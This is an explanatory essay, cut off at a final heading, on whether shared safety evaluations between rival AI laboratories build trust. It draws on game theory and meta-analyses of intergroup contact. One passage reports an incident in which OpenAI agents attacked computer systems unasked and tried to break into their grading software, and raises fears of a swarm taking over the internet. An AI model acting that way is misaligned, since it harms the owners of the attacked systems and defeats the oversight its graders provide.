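# Can joint technical safety work build trust between rival AI laboratories?

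## Why AI laboratories distrust one another and what trust would change

Joint technical safety work is work that rival AI laboratories do together to find or reduce the dangers of their systems. An AI laboratory here means a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main competitors in 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI. Meta and Microsoft also compete with them. In a shared evaluation, one laboratory runs its safety tests on another's model, or several laboratories use a common set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models this way in 2025. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Laboratories can also respond to an incident together or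 warn each other about people who misuse their models, and there is a plan for a joint standards body.

Joint safety work is useful even if the companies go on disliking each other, because a rival can still find real flaws. A more ambitious hope is that it will make them trust one another, and that laboratories with more trust could agree to things none of them will do alone, such as slowing down. That hope could fail if engineers come to trust each other but their companies do not, or if a company learns things about its partner that lower its opinion. It could also fail because, in some situations, even complete trust would not change what a laboratory does.

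### What trust between laboratories consists of

Trust here means a willingness to depend on another party's conduct when that conduct could harm you. The idea comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, which proposes that this willingness rests on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is a wish to do well by the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, including honesty and keeping promises.

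Suppose one laboratory discovers a way to make a rival's model give instructions for a cyberattack, and reports it privately. The discoverer depends on the rival to be capable of understanding and fixing the problem (ability), and to fix it rather than quietly drop the matter (integrity). The rival depends on the discoverer not to use the finding as advertising (benevolence). Between competitors, benevolence means at most that neither company will use safety work to hurt the other.

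A laboratory can trust a rival on one of the three grounds but not on another. Its leaders may think the rival's engineers are superb and its promises are worthless. Trust can also be misplaced, because it is an attitude towards a rival that may not be trustworthy. A laboratory that trusts an untrustworthy rival is worse off than one that suspects it.

Trust between researchers or teams is different from trust between their companies. Two researchers may trust each other because they once worked together; several of Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Two teams may trust each other's test reports because earlier reports proved accurate. Trust between companies is a belief about what the other company's leaders, board and investors will do when keeping a promise would hurt the business, and red-teamers seldom make decisions such as when to release a model. Personal trust also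 follows people when they change jobs. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another company, and any trust people elsewhere had in Babuschkin has presumably moved there too.

Verification means checking what another party has done instead of taking its word. It partly replaces trust, because a laboratory that can inspect a rival's training runs relies less on the rival's honesty. But inspectors see only what they have access to, so laboratories still need some trust to cover the rest. Verification can also build trust over time if the checks keep confirming what the other side said.

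### What the laboratories doubt in one another

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four laboratories that had feuded for years agreed in public within nine hours. That morning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) describes the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

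*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to break into the software that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei reported similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every company to act as if it had suffered the same thing, rather than presenting the incident as proof of a competitor's incompetence. Amodei's doubt is about the ability of the whole industry, including Anthropic.

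The agreement of 12 September probably involved little trust. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a diagnosis and a direction, and a person can do that while thinking poorly of whoever proposed them. According to Berkowitz's account of the endorsements, none of the three named a model that his company would hold back.

Amodei's plan was also designed for parties that do not trust each other's word. Its first step would place outside evaluators inside each laboratory, with access like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei calls this the key to verifying any promise about pace. The second step is common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for the other laboratories. According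 to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. By November Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. This is real progress, but most of it is towards verification by outside bodies, and it doesn't show what the laboratories think of each other.

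The proposal to slow down drew suspicion from the start, much of it from people outside the laboratories. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and argued against letting the industry police itself. Rivals have a particular reason to take that point seriously, because a slowdown that preserves the current order benefits the leader. Even a sincere proposal from the leader therefore looks self-interested to the company in third place.

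By late November the leaders were quarrelling in public over whether people should one day hand decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, do so. Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks about turning "life-critical" cases over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had defended people's agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described accepting such a handover as a view that is very common in AI safety circles but not welcomed by everyone there.

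Anthropic gave a different account. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to read the remarks as a wish to surrender free will and insisting that AI remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished government by AI, which he opposes, from AI that carries out a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he also accuses rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". On this view, they repeat slogans about human control but build the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with the criticism of the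 other chief executives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, so the dispute was not simply between Anthropic and the rest.

Both complaints are about integrity, but in different senses. Wang and Altman object to a principle, and testing a model cannot settle whether a principle is acceptable. Amodei charges that words and conduct do not match, which is at least partly a factual matter that outsiders with enough access could investigate.

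On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began to trade, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' supporting charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, and that in February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitments to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The prominent signatories are mostly academics and campaigners, so the statement is poor evidence of what OpenAI or Google DeepMind think of Anthropic. But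 it does show how a withdrawn promise looks to people who had relied on it, and a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise can see the same record.

Amodei defends that record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and let competition spread them. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Sceptics and supporters can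 both accept most of these facts, but they disagree about whether a company that races in order to spread careful practices will still hold back when that means losing the lead.

### When trust changes what a laboratory does

An example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show why that question matters. Two laboratories each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice, counting everything from profit to the risk of catastrophe.

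| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both slow. The danger lies in slowing alone, which yields 0. Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of the laboratory's leaders, that the rival will slow. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, because the other outcome adds nothing. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good as racing when

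4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

A laboratory that sees a 60% chance that its rival will slow down should race, while an otherwise identical laboratory that puts the chance at 70% should slow down. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, and it is where trust makes the most difference. If the laboratories doubt each other, or each suspects that the other doubts it, both can end up racing, with a payoff of 2 each, even if neither is selfish or reckless.

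The more rivals a laboratory has, the more it must trust each one. If slowing down is worthwhile only when three rivals all slow too, and they decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to do so to give a 2/3 chance that all three will.

The result changes if racing while the rival slows is worth 5 instead of 3, because the laboratory that gets ahead wins most of the market or a lasting technical lead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and the condition for slowing becomes 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a laboratory certain that its rival will slow does better by racing, for 5 instead of 4, and the rival can work out the same thing. In this situation, a prisoner's dilemma, more confidence in the rival's reliability would not change either laboratory's choice. Goodwill could still matter if it changed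 the payoffs, for instance because a laboratory's leaders came to dislike betraying a partner.

Changing the consequences can help in the second case. A penalty worth 2 for racing against a rival that has slowed would bring the 5 back to 3 and restore the stag hunt. Repetition can help too. Suppose the laboratories face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race for good once it catches the other racing. A laboratory that breaks restraint then gets 5 once, followed by 2 instead of 4 in every later round. With these payoffs, restraint is at least as good as racing if each laboratory values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each can see what the other did and no single round is decisive. If self-improving AI gave the first company to build it a lead that nobody could close, there would be no later round in which to punish that company for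 racing.

Verification also helps in the stag hunt. Suppose inspectors would detect a racing rival early enough for the other laboratory to resume work, so that slowing alone yields 1 instead of 0. The probability that the rival will slow then needs to be only 1/2, rather than 2/3, because a laboratory loses less if its trust is misplaced.

It is disputed which of the two games the laboratories are in, and the numbers above are only illustrations. Amodei writes as if it were closer to the stag hunt, arguing that coordinated pacing would give safety researchers more time without the companies losing their commercial advantage. The financial stakes suggest a stronger temptation to defect. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. China complicates both games. Berkowitz quotes Amodei conceding that democracies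 can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, since Chinese projects outside the agreement would otherwise overtake them.

### How anyone could tell that trust had changed

Researchers could measure trust directly by asking staff at each laboratory to rate every rival on ability, benevolence and integrity before and after a joint exercise, then comparing those who took part with colleagues who did not. They would need to question executives separately, because red-teamers may come to trust a rival more while the people who set release dates do not. No published survey of this kind appears to exist, so claims that the laboratories trust each other more, or less, than they did a year ago rest on public statements and conduct.

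It is hard to tell from laboratories' conduct whether they trust one another. Repeated exchanges of tests are one sign that they do. A company may take part in one exchange for publicity, but agreeing to another after its rival has published something embarrassing about it suggests that it believes the rival acted fairly, though it could also have agreed because regulators had come to expect the exercise.

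Deeper access is a better sign of trust. Access ranges from the product that any customer can use, to a version with its safeguards switched off, to an unreleased model, to the training process and the records of what went wrong. The laboratory that grants access shows some trust that the visitor will not exploit what it finds, while the visitor is verifying. Embedded evaluators have near the deepest level of access, with desks, badges and company laptops in the arrangement that ABC News describes, but they work for independent organisations such as METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Giving a competitor's staff the same access would require much more trust.

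Restraint that requires a sacrifice is the most informative sign, if it is the right kind of restraint. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is much easier for a trustworthy party than for an untrustworthy one. In September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This may be a costly signal, since it postponed a very large sale of shares, though companies delay share sales for many reasons. But even a clear sacrifice would be evidence that OpenAI deserves trust, and would show little about whether OpenAI trusts anyone. To show that it trusts a rival, a laboratory would have to risk something on the rival's behaviour, for example by holding back a finished model in the expectation that the rival will do the same, or by accepting the rival's test results without rerunning the tests.

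## How much contact between groups reduces hostility

Contact between groups usually reduces hostility, but by less than psychologists once believed. Researchers have studied this effect, which they call intergroup contact, for more than seventy years. Their experiments bring together people from groups that dislike or fear each other, such as Hindus and Muslims in India, refugees and locals in Uganda, or Democrats and Republicans in the United States. As the experiments have become larger and stricter, the average effect has shrunk from about 0.4 standard deviations to about 0.1. They are the closest large body of experimental evidence for AI laboratories, because nobody has randomly assigned laboratories to work together or apart and then measured how their staff viewed one another.

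### Allport's hypothesis and the first large review

The best-known version of the idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice comes from the American psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Allport did not think that just any contact would help, but he expected it to when four conditions held. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) lists them as equal status between the groups in the situation, common goals, cooperation between the groups, and the support of authorities, law or custom. Equal status here means status in the situation, not in society at large. Two army recruits of the same rank have it even if one comes from a rich majority and the other from a poor minority.

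Allport could draw on studies of desegregation from the 1940s and early 1950s. In the US Merchant Marine, white seamen who had made more voyages with Black sailors had more favourable racial attitudes, though perhaps more tolerant seamen were more willing to sign on again. Deutsch and Collins partly avoided this problem by studying public housing. Two projects in Newark housed Black and white residents in separate buildings, while two in New York assigned apartments without regard to race or personal preference. White women in the New York projects thought better of their Black neighbours than those in the Newark projects did.

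Pettigrew and Tropp's meta-analysis of the following half-century of research averaged the results of 515 studies, covering 250,089 people in 38 countries. They found a correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, and in 94% of their samples people with more contact were less prejudiced.

A correlation is hard to compare with the result of an experiment, so later reviewers use a standardised effect, written σ. This is the difference between people who had contact and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, puts the 2006 average at 0.43σ. If people rated their trust in a group from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.43σ would be a gain of almost 0.9 points.

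However, about 95% of the 515 studies did not assign contact at random, which leaves open whether contact made people tolerant or tolerant people sought contact. To address this, Pettigrew and Tropp looked separately at settings where people had little choice about whom they met. They also cited earlier surveys in which contact seemed to reduce prejudice much more than prejudice reduced contact. They reported that the more rigorous studies had found larger effects, and many psychologists considered the matter settled.

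### How missing results inflate an average

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the evidence on contact between groups in 2019. They included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. According to Lowe's account of their work, 27 experiments qualified, 70% of them in the United States and almost half with college students. The average effect was 0.39σ, close to the older figure, so self-selection did not seem to have produced the earlier result. But in the three experiments with a pre-analysis plan, a detailed description of the intended analysis registered before the experiment, the average effect was 0.016σ, close to zero.

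Three experiments are too few to settle much, and they took place in unusual settings: doorsteps in Florida, vocational classes in Nigeria and army barracks in Norway. But across the 27 experiments, less precise ones tended to report larger effects, and this second pattern supports the same conclusion.

Publication bias could produce that pattern. Statistically significant results are easier to publish, and researchers often don't write up disappointing ones at all (the file drawer problem). Suppose that contact improves attitudes by 0.1σ and that many teams test it with 30 people in each group. Their estimates will vary widely by chance, and a team needs an estimate of about 0.5σ for its result to be significant by the usual standard. If only the teams with significant improvements publish, the published average will be about 0.6σ, six times the true effect. Teams with 500 people in each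 group can detect much smaller effects, so if they too publish only significant improvements, their published average will be about 0.17σ. When small studies report larger effects than large studies do, other small studies with weaker results may well have gone unpublished.

Selective reporting, also called p-hacking, distorts results within a single study. Researchers who measure ten unrelated outcomes of a useless programme have a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. If they build the paper around that outcome, or try several statistical models and keep the most favourable, the programme will appear to work. Honest researchers can do this too, since someone who believes in contact may sincerely conclude that the outcome that improved was the important one all along.

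Pettigrew and Tropp had also checked for publication bias. They compared the published studies with 88 unpublished ones, most of them dissertations, and calculated how many unseen studies with no effect it would take to make their average statistically insignificant. They concluded that publication bias did not explain their result. But the calculation supports only the claim that the effect is above zero, and their average could still be several times too large.

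Pre-registration is a better safeguard. Researchers publicly record which outcomes they will treat as primary before they analyse the results. Anyone can then check whether they dropped an outcome or never published a registered experiment.

### Two recent averages and why they differ

Lowe, an economist at the University of British Columbia, therefore started from the public registries instead of the published literature. A search produced 2,483 registrations, of which 53 were eligible. Lowe found results for 41 of these experiments, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the effects on outcomes that the researchers had registered as primary. The results did not show the usual signs of bias. Less precise experiments did not show significantly larger effects, and results did not bunch just above the threshold of significance. If the 12 eligible experiments whose results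 Lowe could not find had smaller effects, even Lowe's averages are somewhat too high.

Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08σ, in 25 experiments. These compare people who did the same thing in different company, for instance footballers in religiously mixed teams and footballers in all-Christian teams. If half of the people would give a favourable answer without contact, 0.08σ raises the share to 54%. (The standard deviation of an evenly split yes-or-no answer is 0.5, and 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04.)

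Contact combined with other measures, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13σ in 22 experiments that compared participants with people who received no programme. Some experiments also compare participants who had more contact with those who had less, including a study that Lowe and three colleagues ran at two-week youth camps in West Bengal. Attending a camp improved relations by 0.15σ among Hindus and 0.1σ among Muslims, but having more teammates of the other religion made no difference on average. Something else in the camps must have helped, and the researchers found some evidence that it was the lectures on an inclusive national identity. Joint safety work also combines contact with other things, such as shared information and public commitments, so if two laboratories get on better after it, the contact may not be the reason.

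*Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026) covered a broader set of studies and found a larger average effect, 0.29σ. It included randomised experiments on in-person contact, whether or not they had been registered, and drew on 61 papers with 209 outcomes and more than 30,000 people. Clochard expresses the effect in terms of a trust game, in which a player decides how many of ten tokens to send to a partner who may or may not send some back. Contact would lead the player to send about one more token. By the same conversion, Lowe's 0.08σ is about a quarter of a token.

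Clochard also found signs of publication bias and p-hacking. Correcting for missing small studies lowers the average to 0.24σ. A more cautious correction, for p-hacking, gives 0.17σ by estimating the full distribution of results from those that did not show a significant improvement. The registered experiments alone average 0.15σ. Effects have also fallen over time, from 0.76σ in the four papers published up to 2000 to 0.16σ in those published since 2021.

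| Review | Randomised experiments included | Average effect | A 50% share rises to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 with delayed measurement | 0.39σ | 70% |
| Paluck, Green and Green | The 3 with pre-analysis plans | 0.016σ | 51% |
| Lowe | 25 registered, contact alone | 0.08σ | 54% |
| Lowe | 22 registered, contact with other measures | 0.13σ | 57% |
| Clochard | 61 papers, in person | 0.29σ | 65% |
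| Clochard | The registered papers among them | 0.15σ | 58% |

The two recent reviews reach different averages mostly because they chose different studies. More than 60% of the papers in Clochard's review were not registered, and leaving them out roughly halves the average. Clochard also pools studies of contact alone with studies of contact in wider programmes. Pooling Lowe's experiments in the same way gives an average of 0.11σ, which is well within the margin of error of Clochard's 0.15σ.

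The choice of outcomes also matters. Clochard used all the main outcomes in each article, while Lowe used only the registered primary ones. Lowe compared the two approaches on 13 experiments that also appeared in a 2024 version of Clochard's review. The effect was 0.04σ with Lowe's coding and 0.12σ with Clochard's. In one of these experiments, for example, the Norwegian army randomly assigned men to share rooms with women. The men held more egalitarian views afterwards, but the effect had vanished six months later. The researchers had registered only the later measurement, so Lowe counted only the null result.

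Lowe's average would be even lower, and further from Clochard's, without online experiments, which Clochard excluded. Seven of Lowe's experiments took place online, mostly as text chats between supporters of opposing American parties, and their effects were about 0.25σ larger than those of the in-person experiments. Lowe suggests that people may be less anxious online, that researchers may run online experiments more carefully, or that participants may find it easier to guess what the researchers hope to hear.

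Clochard's wider sample is useful for studying why effects vary. The registered experiments are a better guide to what a new programme would do, and their average effect is between 0.08σ and 0.15σ.

### What to expect from a new programme

Contact works better in some places than in others, so even a perfectly measured average would not be enough to predict how the next programme will turn out. Lowe estimates that the true effect of contact alone varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.1σ, which is larger than the average effect of 0.08σ. If effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 21% are below zero. Both the average and the spread are uncertain, and allowing for this raises the share to about a quarter.

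Lowe reports a predictive interval, the range in which the effect of a new programme should fall with a given probability. (A confidence interval describes only how precisely researchers know the average effect.) The middle half of new programmes should have effects between roughly 0 and 0.15σ, and 95% should have effects between −0.2σ and 0.35σ. If half of people would give a favourable answer without the programme, an effect at the bottom of the wider range would lower that share to 40%, and one at the top would raise it to about 67%.

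Clochard found that only 8 of the 209 outcomes were significantly negative. This is compatible with Lowe's estimate, because most of the negative effects that Lowe predicts are too small for an experiment of ordinary size to distinguish from zero. A few experiments have found that contact backfired.

It is also hard to predict which programmes will do well. Clochard tested many features, including the type of activity, the participants' age and the kind of prejudice, and the best combination explained less than 30% of the variation in effects. In Lowe's data, longer contact did not have larger effects, and in-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest.

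Effects this small are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08σ, an experiment that measures attitudes once, at the end, needs about 2,450 people in each group, compared with about 100 for an effect of 0.39σ. Surveying people before and after lowers the number, but not to the few dozen employees who might take part in a shared evaluation. A staff survey after such an exercise could detect a dramatic change in trust, but it would almost certainly miss a change of the size that contact usually brings, so the laboratories could learn very little from a null result.

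### Contact in everyday life

People at rival laboratories also meet outside organised programmes, at conferences or when they change employers. Researchers study this everyday contact by surveying the same people several times. They test whether people who report more contact in one survey have warmer attitudes in the next, after adjusting for their earlier attitudes. Pettigrew and Tropp cited such studies as evidence that contact reduces prejudice over time.

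Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, re-analysed 31 such datasets from 21 published studies, with 33,348 participants. The statistical model often used in the field gave a small but significant effect of 0.054. This figure is on a correlation scale, so it is not directly comparable with the σ figures.

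Stable traits can make contact appear to reduce hostility when it does not. People who strongly value obedience and conformity, for example, tend to have little contact with outsiders and to dislike them, year after year. Little contact in one survey then predicts negative attitudes in the next, even if contact has no effect. The standard model only partly corrects for this, because a single earlier measurement captures a lasting trait poorly.

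Friehs and colleagues therefore tried two stricter models. The first takes account of every earlier survey as well as the latest one, and the effect fell to 0.019. The second separates each person's usual levels of contact and warmth from temporary departures from them. The researchers used it to test whether people who have had more contact than is usual for them later feel warmer than is usual for them, and the effect was 0.008. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The usual levels of contact and warmth correlated at 0.31, so people who generally have more contact do have warmer attitudes, but when a person's contact increased, warmer attitudes did not reliably follow. Similarly, unpleasant contact predicted colder attitudes in the standard model, but not reliably in the stricter ones.

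Friehs and colleagues warn against reading this as a refutation of Allport. Only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough to detect effects of the usual size. Most of the datasets also followed people in settled routines, and a first meeting or a sharp break with habit may change attitudes more. A first joint evaluation between two rival laboratories would be such a break.

The re-analysis also suggests caution in comparing employees who took part in joint work with colleagues who did not. If the participants trust the rival more, they may have volunteered because they already trusted it. Similarly, the laboratories that agree to test each other's models may be the ones that distrusted each other least to begin with.

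### From prejudice to trust between companies

None of these experiments involved competing firms. Of Lowe's 41 experiments, 29% concerned ethnicity or caste, 20% immigrants, refugees or displaced people, 15% religion, 15% political parties and 10% gender. Two experiments on the police are the closest to contact with an organisation. In one, in France, Clochard had students meet police officers for about ten minutes, then measured the students' trust in those officers and in the police generally. But students and police officers do not compete for customers, and the students had no secrets to protect from the officers.

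Participants were also younger than most people who run a laboratory. In 44 of Clochard's 61 papers, their average age was 25 or below. Effects tended to be smaller among older adults, but this may be because those studies were larger and more precise.

Most contact was short, too. The median in Lowe's experiments was one hour, and half of the programmes introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. Engineers who test a rival's model together would probably spend far more time with their counterparts, but the experiments give little support for expecting a stronger effect from longer contact. One programme in Afghanistan trained locals alongside migrants for more than 300 hours. It had no effect on how the locals felt about migrants or behaved towards them, either soon afterwards or at least eight months later, and the study was precise enough to rule out all but small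 effects.

A more serious limit is what the experiments measured. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 were answers to survey questions about the other group, and researchers collected 117 of the 209 during the contact or immediately after it. Participants can often guess which answer would please the researchers. Lowe found that effects were almost 0.1σ smaller when participants had real money at stake or researchers observed what they did, as one would expect if some participants had answered surveys to please the researchers. But Clochard found slightly larger effects on behaviour than on survey answers, so it remains unclear whether surveys overstate the effect of contact. Executives who have just announced a joint project have much stronger reasons than student volunteers to say that it went well.

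Most survey questions asked about warmth or stereotypes. Warmth is related to benevolence, one of the three grounds for trust between laboratories, but it has little to do with competence or with whether a company will keep a promise that hurts its business. Trust games are more relevant, but they test whether one person will risk a small sum on another. An executive who delays a model because a rival has promised to do the same risks far more, and relies on an organisation rather than one person.

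Clochard makes a related criticism of the whole field, which is that researchers seldom establish why participants were hostile. Some people dislike a group whatever its members do, while others are hostile because of a belief, true or false, about how its members tend to behave. It is still unclear whether contact changes the dislike or the belief. Much of the distrust between AI laboratories seems to come from beliefs about behavior, since it concerns withdrawn commitments and the pressure to win. Working together might correct such a belief if it is wrong, but if it is right, a laboratory that becomes friendlier to its rival has only made itself easier to exploit.

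## Which conditions help and whether trust extends from a partner to the partner's company

If the results of contact vary, laboratories might hope to improve them by designing the contact well. The usual guide is Allport's four conditions: common goals, cooperation, equal status and the support of authorities. Experiments that varied one of these conditions mostly suggest that it helps, but programmes that met all four have done no better than those that did not. Successful contact also tends to improve people's views of the individuals they met more than their views of the whole group. This is a serious problem for laboratories, because an engineer who comes to trust three people at a rival may not trust the company itself.

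### Common goals and cooperation

Lowe tested the effect of common goals by randomly assigning men from different castes in Indian cricket leagues to play on the same team or on opposing teams. Both teammates and opponents had contact with other castes, but only teammates shared a goal. Playing with men from other castes had strong positive effects on how participants later behaved toward other castes. Playing against them seemed to do harm, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

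Rival laboratories are both teammates and opponents, as the castes were in these leagues, where a man could play both with and against men of other castes. *Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021), the original article on the experiment, found that taking part in a league reduced divisions between castes overall, so the benefit of having other-caste teammates outweighed any harm from facing other-caste opponents. But the players had little at stake in a cricket match, whereas laboratories compete for customers, staff and perhaps a lasting technical lead, and their joint safety work is a tiny part of their relationship.

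Lowe also varied the incentive to cooperate within teams. Some players were paid for their own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete, and others were paid for their team's performance. Mixed teams had similar benefits under both schemes. So a little rivalry inside a joint project need not spoil it if everyone wants the project to succeed. Two red-teamers who each hope to find the worst flaw in a model can probably still get along. The cricket result is less reassuring about competition outside the project, where one company's gain may be the other's loss.

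How work is organised may matter more than how people are paid for it. Ghosh (2023), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, randomly assigned 586 men at a food factory in West Bengal to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu and Muslim teams for four months. Some teams did jobs that required continuous coordination. On a fast conveyor belt, for example, each worker picks up every second or third item, and if one falls behind, the whole belt has to slow down. Other teams did jobs that required less coordination. In the mixing room, one man weighs ingredients, another arranges the flour buckets and a third runs the mixer, so a slow worker does not immediately hold up the others.

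At first, mixing the religions lowered output where the work was tightly linked. Production lines with mixed teams in those jobs made over 20% less than lines with mixed teams in loosely linked jobs. The gap averaged about 5% over the whole experiment and had fallen below 1% by the end of the fourth month. In the loosely linked jobs, mixing had no clear effect on the teams' performance.

But the teams that started worst were also the ones where attitudes improved. Hindus who had worked with Muslims in tightly linked jobs were 17 percentage points more likely than Hindus in all-Hindu teams to say they were always comfortable taking orders from Muslims. They also scored 18 points higher on a scale of comfort in communicating with Muslims, and 17 points higher on willingness to join a mixed team in future. In the looser jobs, Ghosh found no statistically significant change in any of these measures.

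Ghosh's favoured explanation is that Hindus who had seldom worked with Muslims expected them to be lazy, and so put in less effort themselves. The Muslims, who had all worked with Hindus before, worked hard anyway, and eventually the Hindus changed their minds because output was so much better than they had expected. The evidence for this is indirect, because the factory did not record individual effort. Muslims were more willing to give up their breaks for teammates, particularly Hindu ones, and mixing lowered output little or not at all in teams whose Hindu members had already had many Muslim colleagues.

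On this account, the improvement came from the efforts of people who were distrusted without good reason, and they made the effort because they expected to work with the same colleagues long enough to benefit. In Ghosh's model, they have no reason to make it in a short collaboration. Outside events could also interfere. During a period of religious tension over a new citizenship law, mixed teams did worse even in the looser jobs.

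Two laboratories that test each other's models separately and then exchange reports resemble the workers in the mixing room. If their engineers built a test together, and neither side could run it without the other's code, they would be closer to those on the conveyor belt. Ghosh's results suggest that the joint test would change opinions more but go worse at first, so an exercise that ended after a few weeks might bring only friction. The comparison works only if the initial distrust is mistaken, because close work would also reveal if one laboratory really were holding back.

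### Equal status and the support of authorities

*Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico* (Greene, Rossiter and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of equal status by pairing 2,454 people with sympathisers of an opposing party for an online task. The pairs spent ten minutes answering trivia questions and discussing whether their fellow citizens valued friendship or professional success more. The researchers told some pairs that both people's answers would count towards a shared reward, and told others that only one person's answers would count.

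Immediately after the contact, participants behaved more tolerantly towards supporters of the other party, whether or not they had worked as equals. Three weeks later, only contact between equals still had an effect. Lowe suggests that Allport's conditions may matter more for how long the benefits of contact last than for their initial size. If so, a survey on the last day of a joint exercise could make a badly designed exercise look as good as a well-designed one.

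The effects of brief contact often fade. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, a ten-minute conversation made supporters of opposing parties more sympathetic to each other, though less so when they disagreed. Most of the effects were short-lived, but two to three weeks later participants were still more willing to have another such conversation. For laboratories, willingness to work together again might be a more realistic early goal than trust.

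Equal status is also easier to arrange for two strangers on a computer than for two companies. Laboratories could give each other the same level of access, the same right to publish and the same time to reply to criticism. That would meet Allport's condition even if one were worth ten times as much as the other. That equality would be harder to maintain if one laboratory owned the better model and its engineers did most of the teaching.

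None of the experiments Lowe describes randomly varied the support of authorities. The nearest thing to a test of strong support comes from the Norwegian army, where recruits of equal rank lived and worked together under officers who required them to cooperate. In one study there, sharing a room with soldiers from ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but did not change their views on whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In the terms used for laboratories, the recruits raised their estimate of one kind of ability.

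Comparisons across programmes also leave it unclear whether support from authorities helps. In the introduction to his review, Clochard reports that programmes with stronger support from authorities had larger effects, but this association does not appear in his detailed results. Joint work requires executives' support, since engineers cannot give a competitor an unreleased model on their own initiative, but nobody has shown how much that support adds to trust once the work is under way.

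### Why good conditions do not predict good results

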